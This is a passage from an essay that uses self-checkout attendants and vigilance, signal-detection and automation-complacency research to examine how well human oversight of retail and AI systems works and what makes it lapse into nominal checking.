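Closer supervision might pay for itself if it prevented enough losses. If the average sale is $25 and missed scans amount to 0.44% of sales, the share that ECR Retail Loss found, the shop loses about 11 cents per sale. Even an attendant who caught every missed scan would not cover the extra 20 cents. Walkaways could add another 0.5%, or about 12 cents. Breaking even would still be hard, because the attendant would have to prevent around 85% of all these losses.

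Moving from nine machines per attendant to six looks much better, because it costs only 5 cents more per sale, and the attendant would cover that by preventing less than half of the missed scans. Faster help also has some value, since a stopped machine cannot serve anyone. The best ratio therefore depends on a shop's wages, sales and losses, so a fixed legal ratio will be too strict for some shops and too loose for others.

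### Withdrawing AI or checking it in name only

Human oversight of AI could run into the same problem. If careful checking uses up much of what an AI system saves, the organisation using it can pay for the checking anyway, stop using the system, or keep it and let oversight become nominal, with a person approving decisions without really examining them.

The last option becomes more tempting the longer a proper check takes compared with doing the work by hand. Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to decide a benefit claim. If properly checking an AI system's decision takes 10 minutes, oversight uses up a sixth of the time the system would save, and the system is still well worth having. But if a proper check means reading most of the file and takes 50 minutes, oversight uses up five sixths. A manager might then allow five minutes per claim and still call it human oversight.

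Most of the Long Beach stores in the follow-up memo chose to stop offering self-checkout. This fits the idea that organisations drop automation when oversight is expensive, but it is weak evidence because the item limit and product bans also made self-checkout harder to run. The stores could also easily send shoppers to their existing cashier lanes. An organisation that has dismissed its caseworkers would find it much harder to stop using AI.

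Any customer can count the attendants and the machines, so the ordinance also makes it difficult for a store to claim oversight without enough staff. A store could still meet the ratio with an employee who barely looks up, particularly if most of the shift is quiet, and a customer would find that much harder to prove.

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight by competent people, but it does not set how many decisions one person may review or how long each review must take. An organisation could cut costs by giving each overseer more decisions, and an outsider would struggle to show when the oversight stopped being effective. Organisations therefore seem more likely to respond to the Act with nominal oversight than by withdrawing their AI systems, although there is no direct evidence because the relevant duties do not yet apply.

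Adding a staffing ratio to the AI Act would not solve this by itself. The work of watching three self-checkouts can vary widely between shops, and the work of reviewing AI decisions varies far more. Reviewing 50 simple address changes might take less effort than reviewing one asylum claim. A regulator could instead set a minimum review time for each kind of decision, but that would not ensure that overseers read the files.

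California Employment Law Report objects that Long Beach is "regulating automation out of existence" and warns that similar rules could spread to other industries. The objection has some force for self-checkout, because a shop loses money on its missed scans and so already has a reason to hire more attendants as long as they save more than they cost. It is weaker for an AI system that decides benefit claims. The applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, and the organisation may even save money, so it has less reason than a shop to pay for careful checking. If such a system is only worth using when nobody checks it properly, it may be better to withdraw it.

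## Vigilance experiments from the Mackworth clock onward

A staffing ratio can give an overseer time to watch, but the overseer still has to notice rare events, sometimes over many hours. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The airmen were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

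### The clock test

In a task published in 1948, Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to watching a pointer. The 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, covering the same distance every second. Sometimes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, so about one move in every hundred was a skip.

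Some participants watched the pointer for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline in many of these tasks ends after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tested ways of preventing the decline. Participants who watched for half an hour and then took a half-hour break recovered completely. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their overall performance worse, but they detected many more skips just after it came. A third group was told that more signals would appear when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this warning made no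 difference.

The call could have helped by encouraging people or by interrupting them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, counts it as an interruption and says that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If that is right, a manager who tells staff to concentrate after they miss errors will probably achieve little.

### Sensitivity and response bias

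A watcher who reports fewer skips may have become worse at telling a skip from a normal move, or may tell them apart as well as before but want to be more certain before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every event gives the watcher some evidence of a signal, that real signals give more evidence on average, and that the watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

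Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define sensitivity (d′) as the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average from everything else. The criterion (c) is where the watcher places the threshold, and it measures response bias, meaning how ready the watcher is to report a signal. The standard formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

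The hit rate is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other events that the watcher reports as signals. z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the watcher is better at telling signals from other events, and a higher c means the watcher is more reluctant to report a signal.

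In a hypothetical example, a watcher starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the hit rate later falls to 70%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Late, if only reluctance has grown | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Late, if only sensitivity has fallen | 70% | 16.7% | 1.49 | 0.22 |

The watcher misses the same number of signals in both late cases, but makes three times as many false alarms if sensitivity has fallen. A watcher who is reluctant to report signals may need to hear that a miss is worse than a false alarm, while one whose sensitivity has fallen may need a rest or a clearer display.

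### The dispute over what declines

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why watchers miss more signals as a session goes on. That year, one team found that watchers became more reluctant to report signals but did not lose sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. Another team found that they did lose sensitivity. By the late 1970s most evidence pointed to reluctance to report. Sensitivity seemed to fall mainly when events came quickly and watchers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

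In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The average effect size was 0.73, but a few very large effects raised it, and the median was 0.55. They concluded that people become worse at telling signals from non-signals in many more kinds of task than researchers had thought.

Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that growing reluctance to report a signal can look like lost sensitivity. People in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms, so their false-alarm rate can barely fall when they become more reluctant. Their hit rate falls while their false-alarm rate stays the same, which lowers the calculated d′.

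A participant in the clock test who has a d′ of 4 and detects 80% of the skips would make about one false alarm every 20 minutes, according to the formulas. If sensitivity stays the same but growing reluctance to report skips cuts the hit rate to 70%, false alarms drop to about one an hour. An experimenter could hardly measure that change in a single session.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. For one group, the other words included some creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they analysed all the words together, but it held steady when they compared the four-legged animals only with the similar creatures. In that comparison, people only became more reluctant to identify a word as a target.

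Fraulini and colleagues disputed this argument in 2017, saying that Thomson's paper ignores large parts of the earlier research, and the 2025 review agrees. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used a different method. They plotted how often 99 young adults reported signals of different strengths at the start and end of a task. This method can also detect lapses, in which a person fails to respond even to an obvious signal. By the end, participants were less sensitive to signals, more reluctant to report them and more prone to lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a large earlier dataset, however, what had looked like a loss of sensitivity appeared to be lapses instead.

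The review concludes that sensitivity may decline in some tasks, but that lapses and very low false-alarm rates can make it seem to decline when it hasn't. It recommends comparing different kinds of task again with better methods. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another recent review, notes that researchers still rely too much on hit rates. So the evidence that people detect fewer signals over time is much stronger than the evidence about why.

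The causes also affect different conditions for effective oversight. Lost sensitivity reduces a person's access to the relevant facts, and a lapse is a failure of self-control. Reluctance may have more to do with intentions, because a reluctant overseer can notice something doubtful and still let it pass, as an attendant might to avoid an argument.

### Too little to do or too much

Some psychologists blame the decline in detection over two hours of watching a pointer on underload, meaning the task is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it. Others blame overload, meaning constant watching uses up mental resources faster than they can recover.

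People find these tasks hard work. Participants often rate their mental workload higher than people doing mental arithmetic rate theirs, and experimenters have measured raised stress hormones during a three-hour watch. Grier et al. (2003) describe findings on workload as consistent with a decline in resources rather than in arousal.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations. They had 266 students watch small ovals flash on a screen and press a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre. Partway through, one group rested for just under two minutes while a message showed the time remaining. Another group switched to watching for a letter, and a third continued with the ovals. Measured sensitivity rose after the rest but fell in both other groups. If boredom were the problem, switching tasks should have helped at least as much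 as resting.

A second experiment, with 521 students, added two memory tasks as interruptions. Students who rested again recovered the most, and those who continued the task recovered the least. The researchers measured sensitivity with a statistic called A′, which later simulations showed can fall when only a person's reluctance to report a signal has changed. But response times also favoured rest, so this flaw is unlikely to explain the whole result. A bigger limitation is that the students worked for minutes, while an attendant or a security guard works for hours.

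Some evidence also supports the underload explanation. A research report from MRC CBU, a psychology unit in Cambridge, describes a 1959 experiment by Bakan in which people on watch missed fewer signals when they had an extra job that kept them attentive. Other experimenters found that slightly more demanding tasks could prevent the decline, but that even more demanding ones brought it back. According to the 2025 review, no single explanation will probably cover every case. An attendant could miss a packet because the store is quiet or because it is too busy.

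### Whether the decline is a product of the laboratory

Few jobs consist of staring at a pointer on a blank surface. Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, argues that the decline is partly a product of the experiments, because experimenters force people to watch a poorly designed display and people adapt by watching it less. Hancock compares this to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment, and wants designers to take responsibility for it instead of blaming the person on watch.

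Some experiments with more complicated displays support him. When participants monitored between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. But in another experiment, people who monitored three displays began to decline from the first signal, so complexity does not always prevent the decline.

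Most evidence from real jobs suggests that vigilance also declines outside the laboratory. Wartime radar operators had the problem before Mackworth built his clock. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall cite research in which CCTV operators detected fewer threats over time even though they knew the work was critical, and a study of lifeguard surveillance that found a decline within five minutes in complex conditions. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to spot pop-up targets, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

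Even jumping spiders respond to fewer targets as time passes. This makes it harder to explain the decline as a human reaction to being told to watch, since spiders presumably don't know what the experimenter wants.

Hancock's practical advice still holds despite this evidence. Sharpe and Tyndall believe that biology makes perfect sustained attention impossible, and they also want employers to redesign the work rather than demand more effort.

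### Why people miss rare targets

People can also miss rare things when they have only just started looking. In the low-prevalence effect, searchers miss a larger share of targets when fewer of the images contain one. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this effect with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lower prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more in a range of other tasks.

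*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an image in a screening task stays visible until the searcher moves on, whereas a participant in the clock test can miss the skip by looking away for a second. A searcher who misses a target has had time to find it, but stops too soon or decides that a suspicious item is harmless. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes both problems. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, answer "absent" faster and become more reluctant to answer "present". Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

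Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which it appeared only when participants learned whether their answers were right, probably because a long run of correct "absent" answers teaches people to expect nothing. Attendants find out immediately when they walk over to a false alarm but may never hear about a packet they overlook. Such lopsided feedback could make them more reluctant to act, although these experiments did not test it.

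### Inserted test images

Many countries require airports to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener detects it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Airports use the results for training and for monitoring individual screeners, and in the United States, screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training.

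Such tests may also make real threats easier to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. One version mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, raising the share with a T to 25%, and gave feedback after each extra display. The students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with hardly any false alarms.

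When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit was larger for whichever letter appeared more often in the test displays. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew attention to shapes like the tested letter and did not make the search more thorough. A screener who mostly sees test images of guns may therefore get better at finding guns without getting much better at finding explosives.

Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve search for rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read the images. Test cases may still be attractive where a second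 reader would cost too much.

### How well the experiments fit attendants and people who review AI

Unlike someone watching Mackworth's clock, attendants walk around, talk to shoppers and are often interrupted, so few would spend half an hour simply watching, even in a stint of two or three hours.

Interruptions such as age checks might keep attendants alert. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in vigilance. But an age check is another task, and Helton and Russell's students recovered best with complete rest. The experiments with 6 to 36 sources are probably a better guide to a busy self-checkout than the Mackworth clock, because people in them missed many signals throughout. Divided attention may therefore limit attendants more than monotony does, except in quiet hours.

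Beck's survey cannot show whether attendants catch fewer missed scans in their third hour than in their first. A shop could test this by having employees pose as shoppers and leave items unscanned at different times in an attendant's shift.

Checking a long queue of mostly correct AI outputs is more like these experiments, because similar material arrives for hours with very few errors in it. The clock test is a reasonable comparison when the reviewer has to watch an AI system's actions as they happen, and baggage screening is closer when each output stays on the screen until the reviewer approves it. If 10 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, a reviewer who misses 10% of errors lets one through, while one who misses 35%, as people searching for rare targets sometimes do, lets through three or four.

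The comparison is limited because finding a false statement in a report takes knowledge and reasoning, and varied reports may hold a reader's interest better than a pointer does. In one experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic and removed the decline in performance over time, but AI errors probably vary too much for a reviewer to learn to spot them that way.

Regular breaks should reduce the decline over time, but they would help less with the low-prevalence effect, which can appear from the start. An organisation could plant errors in the queue, as airports do with threat images. To raise the error rate from 1% to 10%, it would have to add 100 faulty outputs to every 1,000 real ones, giving the reviewer 10% more work. It would also have to guess what real errors look like. If most of the planted errors were invented citations, reviewers might get better at catching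 those and still miss a wrong drug dose.

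## Experiments on automation complacency

In most vigilance experiments, participants did all the watching themselves. Attendants and people who oversee AI usually share the job with software that catches most problems first, so they have to find the few it misses. They may also become complacent because the software usually works.

Aviation investigators worried about complacency before anyone had measured its effects. A NASA manual for classifying aircraft incidents described it as self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful because they assume, without justification, that all is well. In the early 1990s, a team led by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman tested whether people miss more problems when software helps them monitor.

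### The flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 participants.

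The participants had three jobs at once. They kept a target in the centre of a window with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge, the software normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes the software missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't respond, the fault disappeared ten seconds after it began.

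Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the software always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between nine and 14 every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

Varying the software's reliability made no significant difference in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, people whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of its failures than people whose software had constant reliability. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate remained low. Both groups had detected most faults when monitoring by hand, so the constant group did not simply contain less able people.

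When the software's miss rate was constant, it made no significant difference whether it missed two or seven of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period. This is surprising, because software that misses seven gives people plenty of reason to watch it. But the subgroups were small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a real difference. The researchers explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way.

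The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes without telling anyone how the session would end. The constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the group that had used varying software.

The 1993 paper also tested people whose only task was to supervise the software. They detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone who looked, and people who also had to manage the joystick and the fuel tanks missed them because those tasks competed for their attention. Self-checkout attendants are in much the same position. Coupons and age checks compete for their attention, and an unscanned packet, like a drifting pointer, is visible only briefly.

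Real systems often fail much less often than twice in ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the software fail only once in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). People who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine faults when monitoring by hand. More of them caught it when it happened in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only watched the engine gauges did equally well early and late, but a group given a simple visual monitoring task also got worse over time, as the vigilance decrement would predict.

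### Why practice and expertise do not remove the effect

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a model in which attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. In the model, characteristics of the system, the situation and the person interact over time. Consistent reliability and a heavy workload both give people reason to pay less attention to the system. A person's experience and attitudes affect how far their attention shifts.

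For example, a new attendant may glance at every trolley even when the warning light is off. After a week of finding nothing, the attendant starts to skip these checks whenever a shopper needs help. If the light fails to flag a packet during a skipped check, the attendant doesn't find out, so the next week seems just as trouble-free even if the light is failing regularly.

This also suggests why practice does not help. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that people cannot overcome it with simple practice. An expert can interpret a gauge faster than a beginner but still has to look at it, and has usually seen the system work correctly many more times. In the flight simulation, people in the constant group had two hours of practice and plenty of failures to learn from, but when they missed a fault, it went away without any sign that they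 had missed it.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of a person using automation, built from simple linked units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the effect of more complex tasks. It has no pride or laziness, so complacency need not come from a character flaw, although people may not learn the way the simulation does.

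The 2010 review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and that both individuals and teams followed bad advice. This is a reason not to rely on the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. It also means that a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may make the same mistake.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways an automated aid can fail, by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system. A control group worked without the aid. For the others, the aid was right every time for several trials, then unexpectedly gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis.

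While the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Both kinds of failure undid some of this, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mostly slowed people down. People whose aid disappeared had to work out an answer themselves, whereas people given wrong advice could accept it.

A self-checkout may have a camera and a warning light that should come on when a shopper fails to scan something. If a shopper leaves cheese unscanned in the trolley and the light stays off, the attendant may miss the cheese through complacency, by never looking, or through automation bias, by trusting the light. A shop that only counts missed items cannot tell which of these happened.

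When a self-checkout misses a problem, its light stays off, as it does during every normal sale, so the attendant can't see that a warning is missing. In practice the dark light works as advice that nothing is wrong, much like the green "OK" light in the flight simulation. Participants in the 2015 experiment, by contrast, could see that the aid had given no diagnosis, so the relatively mild effect of missing advice may not apply to attendants.

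A camera can also give advice that is plainly wrong, such as flagging the milk when the shopper failed to scan the cheese. The attendant, standing right beside the trolley, then asks the shopper to scan the milk again and walks away satisfied.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident. A checkout could show an amber light when the camera's view is blocked, so that the attendant would not take the lack of a warning to mean there was no problem. The light would have to be rare, though, or the attendant would soon stop looking up for it.

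### When checking rarely is sensible

A person can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected that a sensible person rarely checks a reliable system, because each check takes time from other work. Someone who checks at the best possible rate will still miss some failures. NASA's definition of complacency required an unjustified assumption that all was well, and a missed failure alone does not show that the assumption was unjustified.

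In this invented example, an unscanned item worth $5 stays visible in the trolley for one minute, and a glance always reveals it. Each glance takes six seconds, which costs 3 cents at a wage of $18 an hour. A "silent failure" is a missed scan that does not set off the warning light. The table adds the cost of the glances to the average value of the items the attendant misses.

| How often the attendant looks | Cost of looking per hour | Total cost per hour with one silent failure an hour | Total cost per hour with one silent failure every five hours |
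|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Every two minutes | $0.90 | $3.40 | $1.40 |
| Every four minutes | $0.45 | $4.20 | $1.20 |
| Never | $0 | $5.00 | $1.00 |

With one silent failure an hour, the attendant should look every minute. With one every five hours, the cheapest policy is never to look, even though the attendant then misses every silent failure. More generally, looking is worthwhile when:

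failures per hour × hours each one stays visible × cost of a miss > cost of a glance

Here the two sides are equal at 0.36 failures an hour, or about one every 2.8 hours.

The cost of a glance also depends on what else the attendant has to do. If people are waiting for help and each glance effectively costs 10 cents, looking every minute costs $6 an hour. That is more than the $5 item is worth, so the attendant should stop looking even if there is one silent failure an hour. This could also explain the contrast in the 1993 paper, where people who also had a joystick and fuel tanks to manage had to take attention away from them to watch the gauges, while people with no other task did not.

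In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out the best way to divide attention in the same kind of flight simulation. According to their model, people should check the gauges equally often whether the software is more or less reliable. Similarly, in the checkout example, looking every minute is best whether the light fails once or ten times an hour, because looking more often would catch nothing extra and looking less often would miss items worth catching.

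When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to results from earlier experiments, they found that people using software whose reliability was constant and high checked less efficiently than others, which fits the complacency explanation. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that complacency had caused the poor monitoring.

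### How to tell complacency from sensible checking

Complacency may still be real despite this objection, but to show it, researchers have to measure how often people check as well as how often they miss something. They could track people's eyes or record when people open the underlying data, then compare the rate of checking with the best rate for the task. In the example with one silent failure an hour, an attendant who looks every minute but misses a packet under a coat is not complacent, whereas one who never looks is, even on a day when the light works perfectly.

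Researchers could also change the failure rate or the consequences of a miss, tell people about the change, and see whether they adjust. If the light began to fail every hour, a sensible attendant would start looking at trolleys, while a complacent one would carry on as before.

The 1992 results give some support to the complacency explanation. People whose software varied in reliability caught far more failures, yet they did not do significantly worse with the joystick or the fuel. This suggests that people whose software had constant reliability could have checked more without doing much worse on those tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a small drop in performance could easily go undetected with only 24 people, and the researchers had told participants to focus on the other two tasks. A missed fault also harmed nobody, so participants had to guess how much it mattered.

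Never checking is riskier outside the laboratory than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that the attendant knows how often the light fails. If a software update makes it fail five times as often, an attendant who never looks will not find out. Occasional checks are therefore useful even when they are unlikely to catch an error, because they show whether the system is still as reliable as people think. The same is true of an AI system whose supplier keeps updating it.

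The best rate of checking also depends on whose losses count. Suppose one benefit decision in 500 is a wrongful refusal that costs the claimant $5,000, and a review costs the agency $5. Each review could prevent an average of $10 in harm, so the agency should review every decision. If it ignores claimants' losses, it will conclude that it should review none. If a caseworker then skims the files, the fault may lie with the incentives in the agency's budget rather than with complacency.

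### Countermeasures

One remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways of deciding when to do this, one based on a model and the other on how well the person was performing. The experiment again used a simulated flight, in which participants supervised an automated engine monitor while steering and managing fuel for three half-hour sessions. Both methods improved participants' monitoring of the automation.

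Switching between manual and automated control seems to do little harm in itself. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, small groups did a task by hand for ten minutes, let software do it for ten, and then took it back, repeating this four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance after people took over again. But while the software was running, people reported only 25% to 50% of its small deviations, depending on the task. They reported these from memory at the end of a block, so they may have noticed more at the time.

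The equivalent for people who review AI decisions would be to decide some cases without seeing the system's answer. The caseworker in the earlier example needs 60 minutes to decide a claim by hand and 10 minutes to check an AI decision properly, so deciding every twentieth claim by hand would raise the average time per claim from 10 minutes to 12.5. An agency might accept the extra time, particularly since it could compare the caseworker's decisions with the system's and learn how often they disagree.

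Varying the reliability of the software had a large effect in the flight simulation, but few organisations would make a good system worse on purpose. Suppose a camera catches 99 of every 100 missed scans and attendants catch none of the rest, so one gets through. If the shop made the camera alternate between 99% and 60%, the camera would miss about 20 in 100 on average. Even if the attendants became alert enough to catch 80% of those, about four would still get through. Planting test errors, as airports do with fake weapons, seems a better way to keep people looking because it doesn't make the real system less reliable.

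Another option is to include failures in training. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, points out that people respond particularly badly the first time automation fails, because they do not expect it. Letting that first failure happen in training should remove some of the surprise. Experiencing failures is not enough by itself, though, since the constant group in the flight simulation met several every half hour and still missed most of them. Trainers would probably have to show people the failures they had missed.

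Designers can also leave more of the work to the person. Wickens describes an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm by hand without guidance, by hand with an orange line showing the route, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials, but on the seventh the line led the arm into a table and the proximity warning failed. The autopilot gave the best results when the guidance was right and the worst when it was wrong. The line alone improved on manual control and did little extra harm when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder, and cites a 2014 meta-analysis that found the same pattern across many studies.

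A better display may reduce the damage from bad advice while keeping the benefits of automation. In experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience, software recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of them too close to a third aircraft. Half the participants had an extra display with a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. The bad advice did much less harm in this group, who also knew more about where the aircraft were. Despite their experience, participants did worse when the advice first failed, which agrees with the 2010 review's finding that expertise does not protect against complacency.

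The altitude display helped because it showed the data behind the recommendation, so people could check the advice quickly. The shop in the earlier example could do something similar by showing the attendant a picture of the trolley next to the list of scanned goods. If that cut a glance from six seconds to two, looking every minute would cost 60 cents an hour instead of $1.80, and would be worthwhile even with only one silent failure every five hours.

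## Alerts and spot checks at self-checkout

An attendant who cannot watch every shopper can still respond when a machine flags a problem. Retailers have added weight checks, cameras, on-screen prompts and exit gates so that someone, often the shopper, takes a second look only when a sale seems wrong. Where people scan goods as they walk around the shop, staff check a sample of baskets instead. How much attention these methods save depends on how often the alerts are right and how much of each basket staff check.

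### What each safeguard can detect

A weight check works only if the shop keeps its records of product weights up to date. ECR Retail Loss warns that outdated records can cause many false alerts. If a supplier switches to a lighter jar for its jam and nobody updates the record, every honest shopper who buys the jam may set off an alert.

Camera systems track goods as they cross the scanning area and compare those movements with the items on the bill. When an item crosses without appearing on the bill, the machine can prompt the shopper to scan it again before alerting an attendant. Early versions often raised false alerts and missed real problems. Suppliers say that newer ones are much more accurate, though they have a commercial interest in saying so. Some retailers are also trying cameras that check loose food on the scale against the shopper's selection, so that weighing grapes but selecting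 onions triggers an alert.

Neither kind of camera shows whether the shopper has paid. To address non-payment, some retailers in ECR Retail Loss' walkaway survey use louder tones, "You haven't paid yet" messages or exit gates. ECR Retail Loss' *Mobile Self Scanning Technologies* describes a gate that opened when the shopper scanned a barcode issued on payment. The gate could not detect unscanned goods, so anyone who had paid for part of a basket could leave with all of it.

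| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who usually responds first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight check | Bagging area and bill don't match | Attendant | Goods left in the trolley, grapes sold as onions |
| Missed-scan camera | An item crosses the scanner without registering | Shopper, if the machine shows a prompt | Goods left in the trolley, failed payments |
| Product recognition | Food on the scale doesn't match the menu choice | Shopper or attendant | Similar-looking products |
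| Personal display | Nothing, as it shows shoppers live footage of themselves | Shopper | Anything the shopper does anyway |
| Exit gate | No proof of payment | Shopper, then attendant if the gate stays shut | Unscanned goods in a paid sale |

Weight checks seem to reduce losses. ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) compared three groups of shops at one grocer. Losses were 52% higher in shops that had self-checkouts with weight checks than in shops with no self-checkouts, and 147% higher where the machines had no weight checks. But the group without weight checks had only 32 shops, and the researchers could not confirm that the groups were otherwise alike.

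Even so, three of the 13 retailers in the 2018 study had switched off their weight checks, mainly because the alerts annoyed customers. Another switched them off at peak times, which keeps the queue moving but removes the alerts when attendants have the least time to watch. A fifth set its machines to ignore the first mismatch in each sale, and reported happier customers and no big increase in losses.

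The estimate that missed scans amount to 0.44% of self-checkout sales comes from two companies that had turned off their weight checks, so it may be too high for shops that use them. It is too low as a measure of all self-checkout losses, because it covers only goods that passed close to the scanner without registering.

### What the 2026 loss report found

Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, collected data from 39 retailers for the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*. According to the university, store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after shops introduced self-checkout. The report also estimated how often different problems occur and what each one costs. The last column of the table below multiplies these two estimates.

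| Problem | Share of self-checkout sales | Average loss each time | Loss per 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| Wrong product selected | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 | About €3 |
| Leaving without paying | Much rarer than missed scans | €88 | €88 for each case |

A walkaway, where a shopper leaves without paying, costs the shop as much as 35 missed scans. If one shopper in 1,000 does this, the shop loses about as much as it would from missed scans in 3.5% of sales. The estimated loss from wrong products is tiny but may be too low, since few systems can detect a bag of grapes rung up as onions.

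It is less clear how common walkaways are. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), citing the Hopkins report, gives a rate of 90 walkaways per 10,000 additional self-checkout sales. At €88 each, they would cost 79 cents per sale, or over 3% of an average sale of €25. That is far above the usual 0.3% to 0.7% in ECR Retail Loss' survey. The figure of 90 may include people who gave up and left the goods behind.

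The 22% increase comes from eight grocers and 1,300 test stores, according to Everseen. It equals 0.26 percentage points, which implies that losses rose from about 1.2% of sales to just over 1.4%. The figure covers losses of every kind, although The Grocer described it as an increase in theft. Retailers' estimates of how many missed scans were malicious ranged from 6% to 80%.

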